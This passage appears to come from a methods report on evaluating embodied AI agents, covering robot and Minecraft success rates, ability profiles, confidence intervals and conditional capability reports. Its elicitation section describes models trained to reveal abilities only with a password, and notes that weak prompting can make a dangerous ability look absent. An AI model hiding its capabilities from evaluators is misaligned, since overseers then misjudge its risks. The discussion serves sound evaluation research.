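The time limit also affected success rates. All the policies turned a mug the right way up more often on the real robot than in simulation, although simulation is usually more predictable. Simulated attempts ended after a fixed time, while an operator decided when to stop the real robot. When the team applied the simulator's limit to the real attempts, the success rate was about as low as in simulation.

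### What to write down

Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise testers to define success in detail before they begin. Three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two counted this as a failure and the third as a success. The attempt would pass if the robot only had to pour the ice into the sink, but not if the cup also had to end upright. They recommend that the person who designs the behaviour write the definition and that someone else judge the attempts, which helps to expose ambiguities.

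They also ask for the number of attempts under each condition, not only percentages. In a pancake task, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. They calculated an 11% probability that the second was actually better. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, there would be almost no doubt that the first was better.

They also recommend showing or describing the starting conditions, explaining how these relate to the training, reporting when the tests took place, and recording partial progress and common failures. For example, a third pancake policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 attempts, but it flipped the pancake every time and usually failed to pick it up afterwards. In another task, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 attempts. In six of its seven failures, the first policy either didn't grasp the bar or dropped it too early.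 The second picked the bar up every time, but in its six failures it moved away from the tray or put the bar somewhere else. The success rates are nearly the same, but the policies need different fixes.

### A language model in a humanoid body

General-purpose language models can also control robots, including legged robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a melody on a toy piano, making a chess move, watering plants and loading a washing machine.

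Each model received a simple objective, such as carrying a box from a table to a shelf, and worked through software that let it write and run code. It first had five practice attempts, each in a new scene. Only the files it wrote, including notes and programs, carried over. It then made ten scored attempts, each starting with a fresh copy of those files. The room, lighting, layout and details of the task changed every time, so a model couldn't simply replay its movements from practice.

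GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra's headline score of 71.0 is higher than its success rate because the test also gives partial credit. The conditions included practice and notes, so 61% is not a first-try success rate.

GPT-6.2 Astra's average combines tasks it had mastered with tasks it couldn't do. It succeeded every time at the piano, at adding numbers on an abacus and at fitting a part onto a cart. Every model also walked to its goal in every navigation attempt without disturbing a package. If those navigation attempts all counted as successes, these four tasks account for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts (35%) at the other six. No model put any laundry in the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at the dishwasher, the models together got five dishes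 into the rack.

*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests in which the robotics company XDOF had the same model control real two-armed robots. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% over 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each, while GPT-6 Astra had averaged 19.6% two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, a task that models had failed in all 143 earlier attempts. The 41.2% and the 61% come from different robots and tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much harder the real world is.

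The prompt and surrounding software affect results here, as they do for language models in household games. In RoboColiseum, another simulated robot test, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it badly. It lifted the pot properly once the instructions told it to hold the handles, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In a separate task, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it had a record of its earlier actions. Without the record, it succeeded in two layouts, and in the other two it picked up the block but kept repeating the same failed attempt to place it. Four layouts are too few to estimate the size of the effect, but the repeated attempts suggest that the record helped by keeping the model from repeating failed actions.

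The type of command available to the model may matter even more. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned to move the robot. With such a controller, the model can choose where the robot should go without working out how to keep it upright.

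## Animal-AI: estimating ability levels instead of listing tasks

Nobody can test a robot from every starting state, and a success rate measured with the camera in one position may not hold in another. A tester can estimate how strong an agent is at a few general abilities, such as navigation and memory, instead of listing more tasks and conditions. The tester can then use these estimates to predict success in a new situation, based on how much of each ability the situation requires.

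Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, compare this to the high jump. If we know an athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that she will almost certainly fail at three, even if she has never tried it. We couldn't predict this from knowing only that she cleared 85% of her past jumps, because we wouldn't know how high the bar was.

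### Arenas from animal experiments

Much of the work on this approach for embodied agents uses Animal-AI, a simulated laboratory from 2019. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent one unit wide that moves around a walled arena of 40 by 40 units. The agent has to reach rewards, which stand for food, and avoid objects that stand for punishments such as electric shocks. Testers can add walls, ramps, tunnels and movable blocks, and they set the time limit and the passing score. The score normally drops with every step, so an agent that reaches the reward by a slow route can still fail.

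Many arenas copy experiments on animals. One classic experiment tests object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. An experimenter hides a reward under one of several cups, and the subject has to pick the right one. Researchers have run versions of the test with infants, primates and parrots. In one Animal-AI version, the agent watches a green sphere drop behind a wall and then has to cross the right ramp to reach it. An agent that takes the wrong ramp can't go back, so it can't succeed by searching everywhere.

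More than 60 entrants competed on unseen tasks of this kind in the Animal-AI Olympics. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) later had three language models of the time control the agent in 40 of the tasks. Children aged 6 to 10 outperformed the models. A total score can't explain such a result, because an agent that never reaches the hidden sphere may lack object permanence, forget which wall the sphere fell behind, or get stuck on the ramp.

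### Ability minus demand

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, separate these causes by comparing results across arenas. If an agent crosses ramps easily when the sphere stays visible, and does well in other tests of memory, a lack of object permanence becomes the likeliest reason for its failure. They call their statistical model a measurement layout. It describes each arena by features that affect success, such as the distance to the reward, and gives the agent an ability level on the same scale. With one ability, the basic formula is

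p(success) = σ(ability − demand), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The margin is the agent's ability minus the task's demand. At a margin of zero, the agent succeeds half the time. The probability of success approaches 100% as the margin grows and 0% as it becomes more negative. If the demand is distance, an ability of 3 means the agent reaches half of the rewards that are 3 units away.

The tester knows the tasks' demands and the agent's results, but not the agent's ability. Bayesian inference estimates that ability by starting with a probability for each possible level, calculating how likely the observed results would be at each level, and updating the probabilities accordingly.

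In an invented example, an agent reaches rewards at distances 1 and 3 but fails at distance 5. To keep the arithmetic short, the example allows only three ability levels, 1, 3 and 5, which the tester considers equally likely before the test.

| Possible ability | Success at distance 1 | Success at distance 3 | Success at distance 5 | Chance of the observed results | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
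| 1 | 50% | 12% | 2% | 0.50 × 0.12 × 0.98 ≈ 0.06 | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 0.88 × 0.50 × 0.88 ≈ 0.39 | 44% |
| 5 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 0.98 × 0.88 × 0.50 ≈ 0.43 | 49% |

The last column divides each chance by the sum of all three. The ability is probably 3 or 5, but three attempts are too few to tell which. At distance 4, which the tester never tried, the three ability levels imply success rates of 5%, 27% and 73%. Their average, weighted by the last column, gives a predicted success rate of about 48%.

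More attempts make the ability estimate more certain. If the agent made ten attempts at each of the three distances and succeeded in 9, 5 and 1 of them, an ability of 3 would have a probability above 99.9%, and the predicted chance of success at distance 4 would be 27%. The agent's overall success rate of 50% would be a much worse prediction for that distance.

Real layouts cover a continuous range of levels and several abilities at once. When strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in another, the layout multiplies the probabilities of success for each. An agent with an 80% chance of seeing the reward and a 50% chance of getting to it would then succeed 40% of the time. A layout can also add a bias, such as a habit of turning right, to the margin, and include a noise level for results that the features don't explain.

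### Sixty-eight contest entrants

Burden and colleagues first applied the method to 68 contest entrants without knowing how any of them worked. They described 69 simple arenas by the reward's size, distance and direction, and used them to estimate each entrant's navigation and visual abilities. A reward directly behind the agent counted as one and a half times as far away.

Two entrants, "Redstone Blockchain AI" and "jinrohs", passed 58% and 57% of the arenas but got different profiles. The layout estimated Redstone Blockchain AI's ability at 1.8 for navigation and 1.6 for vision, and jinrohs's at 3.0 and 1.0. A user might therefore choose jinrohs to reach large, distant rewards and Redstone Blockchain AI to reach small ones nearby. However, the estimates are so uncertain that the two entrants' abilities may not differ. The standard deviation for jinrohs's navigation, for example, is 1.1.

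The arenas were too easy to show the limits of the best entrants' abilities. The contest winner passed 99% of them and received a navigation level of 4.8, on a scale that stops at 5.3 because no reward was further away. These results are therefore little guide to how it would do with rewards twice as far away.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. As printed, the formula gives an agent with the best possible vision only an 87% chance of seeing the largest reward, which doesn't fit an entrant that passed 99% of the arenas. The team may have avoided this problem in its calculations, since the paper allows for rescaling the inputs, but the mismatch shows how much a prediction can depend on the choice of curve.

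To test the predictions, the team repeatedly withheld a fifth of the arenas and estimated abilities from the rest. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower is better, and always predicting 50% scores 0.25. For entrants that passed between 20% and 70% of the arenas, the layout predicted results better than the entrant's overall success rate did.

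### Thirty agents with known abilities

Nobody knows the true abilities of the contest entrants, so Burden and colleagues also invented 30 agents. Half of the team wrote rules for how often each agent would pass each kind of arena, then used those rules to generate results. One agent, for example, passed 95% of arenas without lava and 10% of those with it. The other half then tried to work out the agents' abilities without seeing the rules.

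The results covered 2,188 arenas, many of them controls in which the reward stayed visible. The layout included seven abilities. The demand on object permanence was the time the reward was out of sight multiplied by the number of possible hiding places.

The second group described about three quarters of the agents correctly. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated ability levels, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column covers the 13 agents whose rules used only features that the layout included.

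| Ability | All 30 agents | The 13 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Navigation on flat ground | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Vision | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Avoiding lava | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Platforms | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Ramps | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Memory | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Burden and colleagues call most of these errors modest, but some are large. For comparison, always guessing 0.5 would give an error of about 0.29 if true abilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. The errors for object permanence and platforms fell by more than half when the layout had the right features, but those for vision and memory did not.

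Despite the errors, the layout usually predicted results on withheld arenas better than the overall success rate did. Its Brier score was lower for 21 of the 30 agents, equal for four, and higher for five. For the agent that struggled with lava, the layout scored 0.067 and the overall success rate scored 0.250. Two of the five agents with higher scores passed every kind of arena at the same rate, so knowing an arena's features couldn't help predict their results.

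These arenas were new but came from the same mix as those used to make the estimates. The test therefore doesn't show how well a layout predicts success under conditions unlike any in the data. Burden and colleagues expect a layout to stay accurate if, for example, the easy arenas are removed, but they don't report testing this.

A wrong profile can also produce good predictions. One agent passed the cup tasks but failed the other tests of object permanence. The layout didn't record the type of task, and the cup tasks were the only object-permanence tests without platforms, so the second group concluded that the agent had trouble with platforms and possibly lacked object permanence. The layout's predictions were still almost perfect (Brier score 0.012) because platforms and task type were linked in the same way in the withheld arenas. The agent would probably pass a new cup task with a platform,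 even though the layout would predict failure.

The method also missed two "fraudsters", agents that went to the place where they had last seen the reward. This strategy works in almost all the arenas, but it fails in some based on an experiment with chicks, in which the lights go out and the reward changes direction in the dark. Only 36 of the 2,188 arenas tested object permanence in this way, and the second group credited both agents with object permanence.

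### General scales for language models

A layout requires someone who knows the tasks well enough to choose their features. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, made this easier for language models. They wrote 18 scales, most of which rate how much of one kind of thinking or knowledge a question requires, such as logical reasoning or natural science. The levels run from 0 to 5 or more. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on these scales.

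A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half of the questions correctly. At each level, the calculation includes only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher than that level. Unlike an average score, an ability level doesn't depend on the mix of easy and hard questions. For example, Llama 3.1 405B reached 4.3 for natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If testers added many copies of the hardest of those questions, its average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

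The team trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict, from the demand ratings, how likely the language model was to answer a question correctly. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that a question the language model got right had a higher predicted probability of success than one it got wrong. The average AUROC fell from 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks to 0.81 for tasks left out of the training and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

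This is good evidence that the demand ratings are useful, but weaker evidence for the ability levels, because the statistical models were random forests, which don't assume that success falls smoothly as demand rises.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version that *Nature* published in April 2026, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. The closest figures in the 2025 paper are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, which apply to familiar tasks. An AUROC isn't the share of correct predictions, so the 88% may not be that share either.

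### Extending profiles to embodied agents

The general scales cover only text, and few of the rated questions involve spatial reasoning or acting in a changing environment. Microsoft says the method can be extended to embodied systems. In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues moved closer to this by profiling six AI systems on 18 abilities, some of which concern objects and space. However, their focus was workplace tasks, and they asked 410 employees how important each ability was to their work but not what level it required. The scores therefore can't show whether a system is good enough for a task.

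Tests of embodied agents have started to group tasks by ability. *A2Eval* (2026) sorts 24,519 test items into eight categories, and MineExplorer labels the capabilities each task needs. But these labels don't show how much of an ability a task demands, which is needed to make predictions from margins. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of 64 benchmarks, warns that an overall score doesn't show how well an agent performs a capability the task requires.

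*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (October 2026) still reports a success rate for each task. No robot policy it tested succeeded in more than 30% of attempts at any task, and none succeeded at object permanence, which the paper attributes to the policies' inability to handle past observations. A layout could estimate how success changes with the time an object is out of sight, but only if the test included some versions of the task easy enough for the robots to pass.

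### Profiles compared with conditional lists

For the invented wood-collecting agent, a conditional list would give success rates in plains and desert but not in other biomes. A layout could use the distance to the nearest tree instead of the biome, then predict the success rate in any region from how far apart its trees are. This advantage grows with the number of conditions, since a dozen features with two values each produce 4,096 combinations, far more than most teams could test.

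These predictions assume that success never rises as demand increases, which isn't always true. The VPT agent trained with diamond rewards did better at mining a diamond from scratch than with everything supplied. A layout that treated missing supplies as extra demand would predict the opposite.

The method would fail more completely for an agent that succeeds with only one odd phrasing. The robot model that could "fire up the stove" but rarely "turn on the stove" came close to this. Suppose a robot always succeeds with "fire up" and never with nine other phrasings, regardless of its distance from the stove. If a tester uses all ten equally often but records only the distance, the best prediction based on the layout is about 10% at every distance. That is correct as an average, but the true rate for any particular prompt is either 100% or 0%.

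To use the layout, the tester would have to place each phrasing on a scale of difficulty, so recording the wording wouldn't be enough. If the tester ranked the phrasings by length, "fire up" might fall in the middle, with failures on both sides, and no ability level fits that pattern. Adding a yes-or-no feature for "fire up" would fit the results, but it wouldn't help predict an eleventh phrasing, and it would give no more information than a list entry that names the successful prompt.

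One of Burden and colleagues' agents was a similar case. It passed only 10% of arenas where the wall hiding the reward was strongly green, but 95% of the others. The layout didn't include colour, so the second group diagnosed a slight weakness with lava instead, and the agent's overall success rate predicted its results slightly better than the layout did.

Real agents can depend on their surroundings in ways that a tester overlooks. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied measurement layouts to a contest about cooperation, whose winner had used fixed rules written for particular environments. They suggest treating the environment as a source of bias. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports results from another contest, for language-model agents in social situations. Layouts predicted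 scores there about as well as linear regression and worse than a more flexible method. For some agents, all three methods did worse than a simple baseline.

An ability level also depends on the test conditions. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which uses the same kind of formula, notes that an agent's estimated ability may include the effects of its tools and supporting software. In EviCraft, for example, the same model would appear much better at finding diamonds if its tools could read the full map. A profile therefore has to state the interface, prompt and budget, just as a list of tasks does.

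A list entry such as "found a diamond in 11 of 30 attempts" is true even if nobody knows why the other 19 failed. A profile is inferred from the results and could be wrong, so testers should check it on conditions they left out of the fitting entirely, as Zhou and colleagues did with whole benchmarks. If a layout fitted without any desert starts correctly predicted results in deserts, that would be a good reason to trust it in other biomes where trees are scarce.

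## How to write a conditional capability report

A conditional capability report is a list of test results with the conditions that produced them. Each entry gives a success rate and its task, starting states, prompts, interface and budget. Without these conditions, the results are of little use, and so is any ability profile based on them. The tester presents the list as a subset of what the agent can do.

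### The argument for reporting a subset

The argument has five steps:

1. An agent's success rate depends on the task, the starting state, the prompt, the interface and the budget.
2. An open-ended agent accepts any instruction and can start from an enormous number of states, so testers can try only a tiny share of the combinations.
3. A success rate measured under one combination doesn't establish the rate under another, unless there is separate evidence that the two are alike.
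4. Test results therefore support claims about the combinations that testers tried. The rest may contain both successes and failures.
5. An accurate report therefore lists results with their conditions and states that the list is incomplete.

The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Suppose a team wants to know when an agent can make wooden planks, and chooses five biomes, four inventories, three positions and five prompts. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 300 combinations. At 2.5 minutes per attempt, as in the STEVE-1 tests, ten attempts at each combination take 7,500 minutes, or 125 hours of game time.

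This grid is practical for one task, because a team running 20 copies of the game at once could finish it in little more than six hours. The same grid for each of MCU's 3,452 tasks would take about 49 years of game time, and testing by both day and night would double that. On a real robot, the grid for one task would need 3,000 attempts, compared with 1,800 in the Toyota team's entire study. Even a complete grid would include only five of the many ways to ask for planks.

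However, testers can estimate the average success rate across the whole grid from a random sample of combinations, much as pollsters do with voters. They could draw 100 of the 300 combinations at random, try each once, and get an estimate accurate to within about ten percentage points.

This is a good reply to the objection that results describe only the cases a tester tried. But the average still depends on which 300 combinations the team chose and how it weighted them. The average may also not match the success rate of any single combination, since 50% could come from 150 combinations that always work and 150 that never do. The claim "succeeds half the time on combinations drawn at random from this grid" is itself conditional, and readers need to know the grid to interpret it.

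The third step is best treated as a default that evidence can override, for example when a profile has correctly predicted results under conditions left out of the fitting. It is the easiest step to object to, because people constantly assume that similar conditions give similar results, and nobody would demand a new test because a cow had moved by one block. But some very reasonable assumptions of this kind have failed for these agents. STEVE-1 sometimes killed a cow when told to "kill" it but never did when told to "hunt" it.

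The argument doesn't apply to every machine. If a robot arm only ever lifts one part from one tray on a fixed command, its makers may be able to test every condition that matters.

The five steps also don't specify which subset of combinations to publish. A developer could follow all five and still list only the ten luckiest combinations out of 300, so each entry needs enough detail for a reader to notice.

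### The fields of an entry

The table lists nine fields. The example is the invented wood-collecting agent, which succeeds 80% of the time in plains with a long prompt.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task and success test | What must be true at the end, and who or what checks it | At least one newly collected log in the inventory, checked by a program |
| Starting states | The conditions, and how the tester sampled them | Plains, morning, empty inventory; 50 random world seeds |
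| Prompts | The exact words or clip, and how the tester chose them | "Walk to the nearest tree and keep hitting the trunk until it breaks"; the best of five prompts on 20 other seeds |
| Interface | What the agent observes, its actions and tools, and what the tools can read | Screen images, mouse and keyboard; no map data |
| Budget | Time or steps, and whether the agent may die and return | 3,000 steps; the attempt ends at death |
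| Trials | The number of attempts, how many worlds they cover, and any exclusions | 50 attempts, one per seed, none excluded |
| Success rate | The count, the percentage and an interval | 40 of 50, or 80% (95% interval: 67% to 89%) |
| Known failures | What went wrong, and nearby conditions that don't work | Four attempts never reached a tree and six ran out of time at the trunk; no successes in desert |
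| Conditions not tried | What a reader might wrongly assume the entry covers | Night, snow, other languages |

The last two fields have to be separate because a blank cell, like the one for breaking stone in STEVE-1's list, could mean either that the agent failed under those conditions or that nobody tried them, and only the first is evidence about the agent.

The prompt field should include how many prompts the tester tried and discarded, because this affects how far to trust the result from the one they kept. The interface field covers what the tools can read, as EviCraft recommends.

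Some details apply to every entry, so the report can state them once at the top. These include the exact version of the agent and hidden settings such as STEVE-1's guidance strength λ, which Lifshitz and colleagues set to 7 for video prompts and 6 for text prompts in their main item-collection tests.

### Three entries for wooden planks

STEVE-1's published list has one entry for crafting planks, with a text prompt and the precondition that the agent has logs. The paper also describes two tests that started without logs. Written out in the new format, they make three entries:

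| | No logs, one prompt | No logs, two prompts | Logs already held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success test | Makes planks; minimum number not stated | Makes planks; minimum number not stated | Not stated |
| Starting worlds | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Prompt | A clip of planks being crafted | A clip of someone breaking wood, then the crafting clip | "make wooden planks, craft wooden planks" |
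| Interface | Screen images, mouse and keyboard | Screen images, mouse and keyboard | Screen images, mouse and keyboard |
| Budget | 3,000 steps | 3,000 steps, with the switch after 1,500 in the example shown | Not stated |
| Trials | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Success rate | Near zero | 70% | Listed as achieved; no rate given |
| Not reported | Text prompts | Text prompts; other times for the switch | Video prompts; different numbers of logs |

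The first column is relevant to someone who expects to get planks from a single request. The second describes what happens when the user knows that planks come from logs and stays to change the prompt. The third would matter most to a developer who wants a language model to plan and STEVE-1 to carry out each step, since the planner would check for logs before asking for planks.

The third entry is the only one without a success rate. Even if it had one, comparing it with the second entry wouldn't show how much starting with logs helps, because the kind of prompt also changed. To measure that, a tester could place logs in the inventory and use the same crafting clip. Ten attempts of 2.5 minutes each would take 25 minutes of play, and 100 would take a little over four hours.

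Marking the blanks "not stated" is useful too, because a reader of the original entry might not notice that it lacks a time limit. A row of such cells is hard to miss, and the next team can see from it exactly what to measure.

### What ten attempts can show

Suppose the 70% came from seven successes in ten attempts. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate which true success rates fit such a result. If p̂ is the observed rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

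(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With 7 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the agent might fail more often than it succeeds or be nearly reliable. With 70 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%.

A simpler formula found in many textbooks, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), works badly for small tests. After ten successes in ten attempts, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, although ten attempts can't prove that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval for the same result starts at 72%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is more conservative, starts at 69%, and for seven successes in ten it runs from 35% to 93%. Choosing between Wilson and Clopper–Pearson rarely changes a conclusion, but a report should name the method so that readers can compare intervals calculated the same way.

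When every attempt fails, the useful figure is the highest success rate that the failures leave plausible. If the true rate is r, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the one-sided 95% bound:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate, r, is about 26%. An agent that succeeds one time in four would fail ten straight attempts about 6% of the time, so "0 of 10" doesn't show that the agent cannot do the task. In EviCraft, the perception-only agent failed all 30 attempts at the End portal stage, which lowers the bound to 9.5%. A tester needs 59 straight failures to get the bound below 5% and 299 to get it below 1%.

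These calculations assume that the attempts are independent draws from the starting states the entry describes. A hundred attempts in only ten worlds may not be independent. If the agent always succeeds in worlds with a tree near the start and always fails in the others, the extra 90 attempts add no information about how common such worlds are, but the formula still gives the narrow interval for 100. The trials field therefore includes the number of worlds as well as the number of attempts.

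Similar mistakes also occur in evaluations of other AI systems. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of analysing AI benchmarks may rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or misjudge uncertainty.

### How picking the best prompt inflates the score

Suppose a tester tries five prompts, ten times each, and reports the best result. If each prompt has a true success rate of 50%, the best of the five will still score 68% on average, because picking the highest score favors prompts that did well by luck. In 61% of such experiments, the best score will be 70% or more.

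The size of the error depends on the number of prompts and the number of attempts at each:

| Equally good prompts | Average best score, 10 attempts each | Average best score, 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 53% |
| 5 | 68% | 56% |
| 20 | 79% | 59% |

An ordinary confidence interval doesn't correct this, because it assumes that the tester would have reported the same prompt whatever the results.

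To remove the error introduced by picking the highest-scoring prompt, the tester runs that prompt again on new seeds and reports only the new attempts. If the prompt's true rate is 50%, the new score will average 50%. Adding the old attempts would bring back part of the error, since ten old attempts that average 68% and ten new ones that average 50% give 59% overall.

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, makes the same recommendation for language models. It calls tuning prompts on the data used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests setting aside two to five test items for exploration, then using 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. It also advises evaluators to record every setting they tried, with reasons for those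 they rejected.

The guide does not cover agents, though it notes that its practices apply to many tests of them. Minecraft can generate a new world from any seed, so its testers have an easier job than people working with a fixed set of exam questions, who must ration their test items. Robot researchers must ration theirs too, because each fresh attempt takes someone's time.

The bias is largest when the prompts are about equally good. STEVE-1's long and short prompts for dirt clearly differed in quality, but fresh seeds would still have given a fairer estimate of how much dirt the agent collects with the long one.

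### Existing practice: cars, game companions and chemistry tests

Makers of self-driving cars already describe what their systems can do in terms of conditions. J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International, defines a system's operational design domain as the conditions in which it is designed to work, which can include the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. A system for traffic jams, for instance, might be limited to motorways, dry weather and low speeds.

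The domain resembles a precondition, but it must hold for the whole journey. If the car is about to leave the domain, a system that relies on a human backup asks the driver to take over, while a more automated one brings the car to a safe stop. Minecraft testers could borrow both ideas. A player who starts at dawn has only about ten minutes of daylight, so "starts in daylight" describes a small part of an hour-long attempt. An agent could also report that it sees no trees, instead of wandering the desert until time runs out.

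The domain describes where the makers intend the agent to work, so it doesn't include a success rate. A buyer also needs test results from inside the domain. A capability report describes where testers measured the agent. The makers may not have designed the agent for those conditions or be willing to vouch for it there.

In Minecraft, *MineNPC-Task* comes closer to a conditional report. According to the paper, its task templates have explicit preconditions. An agent running GPT-4o played alongside eight experienced players and attempted 44 tasks, divided into 216 subtasks. It failed 71 subtasks (33%).

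Each subtask's record lists its parameters, the earlier subtasks it depends on, any question for the player and the success test. The record has no field for preconditions, but many of them appear as subtasks, such as checking the inventory for a diamond pickaxe or making sure a crafting table is accessible. This works well for an agent that is about to act, since a failed check shows it what to fix. In one illustration, the agent plans to look for oak trees within 100 blocks, asks the player whether any are nearby, and reduces the distance to 10 after the answer.

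The arrangement is less helpful to a reader of the results. The software can record the biome, weather, time and agent's inventory, so the team could have compared success rates from different starting states, but the paper breaks down failures only by cause and task type. The 33% is therefore an average over whatever situations eight players happened to be in. The paper reports known failures, led by 24 errors in the code the agent wrote and 10 problems with tools or inventory, but its five categories add up to only 52 of the 71.

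Two other conditions would need their own entries. The first is the prompt, because five of the eight players got the agent through a task it had previously failed, and they did so by changing the prompt to simplify the goal, clarify details or guide the agent by hand. The second is what the agent can perceive, because the rules treat everything in the loaded chunks, including buried ore, as a rough substitute for what it can see.

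Outside games, the closest thing to a full reporting standard covers tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts and drew up a checklist for the reports that developers publish with their models, along with a three-page template. They believe the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects.

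Much of the checklist matches the fields above. It covers the number of test items and the scoring method, the exact model version, the techniques used to bring out the model's abilities, the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. It has no separate item for the starting state, which makes sense for written questions but would be a serious gap for a robot.

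The checklist also includes items that would improve a report on an embodied agent. One is a human baseline, with a description of how the people's test differed from the AI's. EviCraft's baseline of 30 volunteers shows how useful this can be. Another item is a statement of what evidence would disprove the report's conclusions, and whether the testers wrote it down before seeing the results.

McCaslin and colleagues stress that their standard covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, and the same is true of the nine fields. A tester could fill in all nine for an agent that collects wood only because it hits whatever is in front of it.

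### Inferring that an ability is absent

Developers who advertise an agent have a reason to choose favourable conditions. When the ability is dangerous, they have a reason to choose unfavourable ones, because an agent that fails under a weak prompt looks safe. An evaluator who wants to conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore has to show that the prompting was good enough to reveal the ability if the model had it.

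Evaluators call this work elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as prompts that break a task into steps, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having copies of a model criticise each other's work. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. That comparison isn't specific to embodied agents, but LiveCraft's results with better tools suggest the effect on them can be just as large.

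*The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out previously hidden abilities in many models, sometimes long after release. It studies this problem by training models to show certain abilities only when given a password. Evaluators can also use such models to test their own methods, since they know the abilities are there. If their methods can't find them, then failing to find an ability in another model is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

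Evaluators also have to decide which failures to count. If a bug cuts off the instructions, the failure is probably weak evidence of what the agent can do, and a small fix may remove it. Some evaluators repair such faults and run the test again. GPT-6 Astra's early exits from Minecraft would be obvious candidates for this treatment. A failure that remains after several serious attempts to fix it is much better evidence of a limit in the agent itself.

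If the worry is that an agent could complete a long chain of steps without help, testing it from a generous start can strengthen the evidence that it can't. An agent that fails the last step even with all the materials, clear instructions and plenty of time is unlikely to complete the chain from nothing. This inference can fail, since the VPT agent trained with diamond rewards did worse when it started beside the diamonds. A careful evaluator would therefore test both the generous start and the ordinary one.

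When an evaluator tries many prompts, a low bound on the average success rate can hide one prompt with a much higher rate. Suppose an agent fails ten times with each of 40 prompts, or 400 times in all. The formula for repeated failures gives an upper bound of about 0.7%, but only on the average over the 40 prompts. One prompt could have a success rate of 26% and the other 39 a rate of zero, and the average would still be below 0.7%. Anyone who found that prompt could succeed after a few tries.

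Repeated attempts matter even with a single prompt. A hundred failures in a hundred trials are consistent with a true success rate of 3%. At that rate, a person who makes 20 independent attempts has a 46% chance of at least one success. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm one success would do and whether failed attempts would attract attention.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out. If developers decide this in advance, they can't lower the bar for "absent" after seeing the scores. The conclusion should also describe the effort behind it, for example that three people spent two weeks on prompts and tools and never saw a success. This helps readers judge how hard the ability would be for someone else to find, though it doesn't prove that the ability is absent.

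### Objections to conditional reports

Much of the length of these reports is avoidable. Nine fields for each of 50 tasks make 450 cells, which may be too many for most readers, who want to know only whether the agent is any good. But entries can share an interface and a budget, and the prompts and logs can go in a separate file. Each entry is then often a single line, such as "Collects a log in plains from an empty inventory within 2.5 minutes: 40 of 50."

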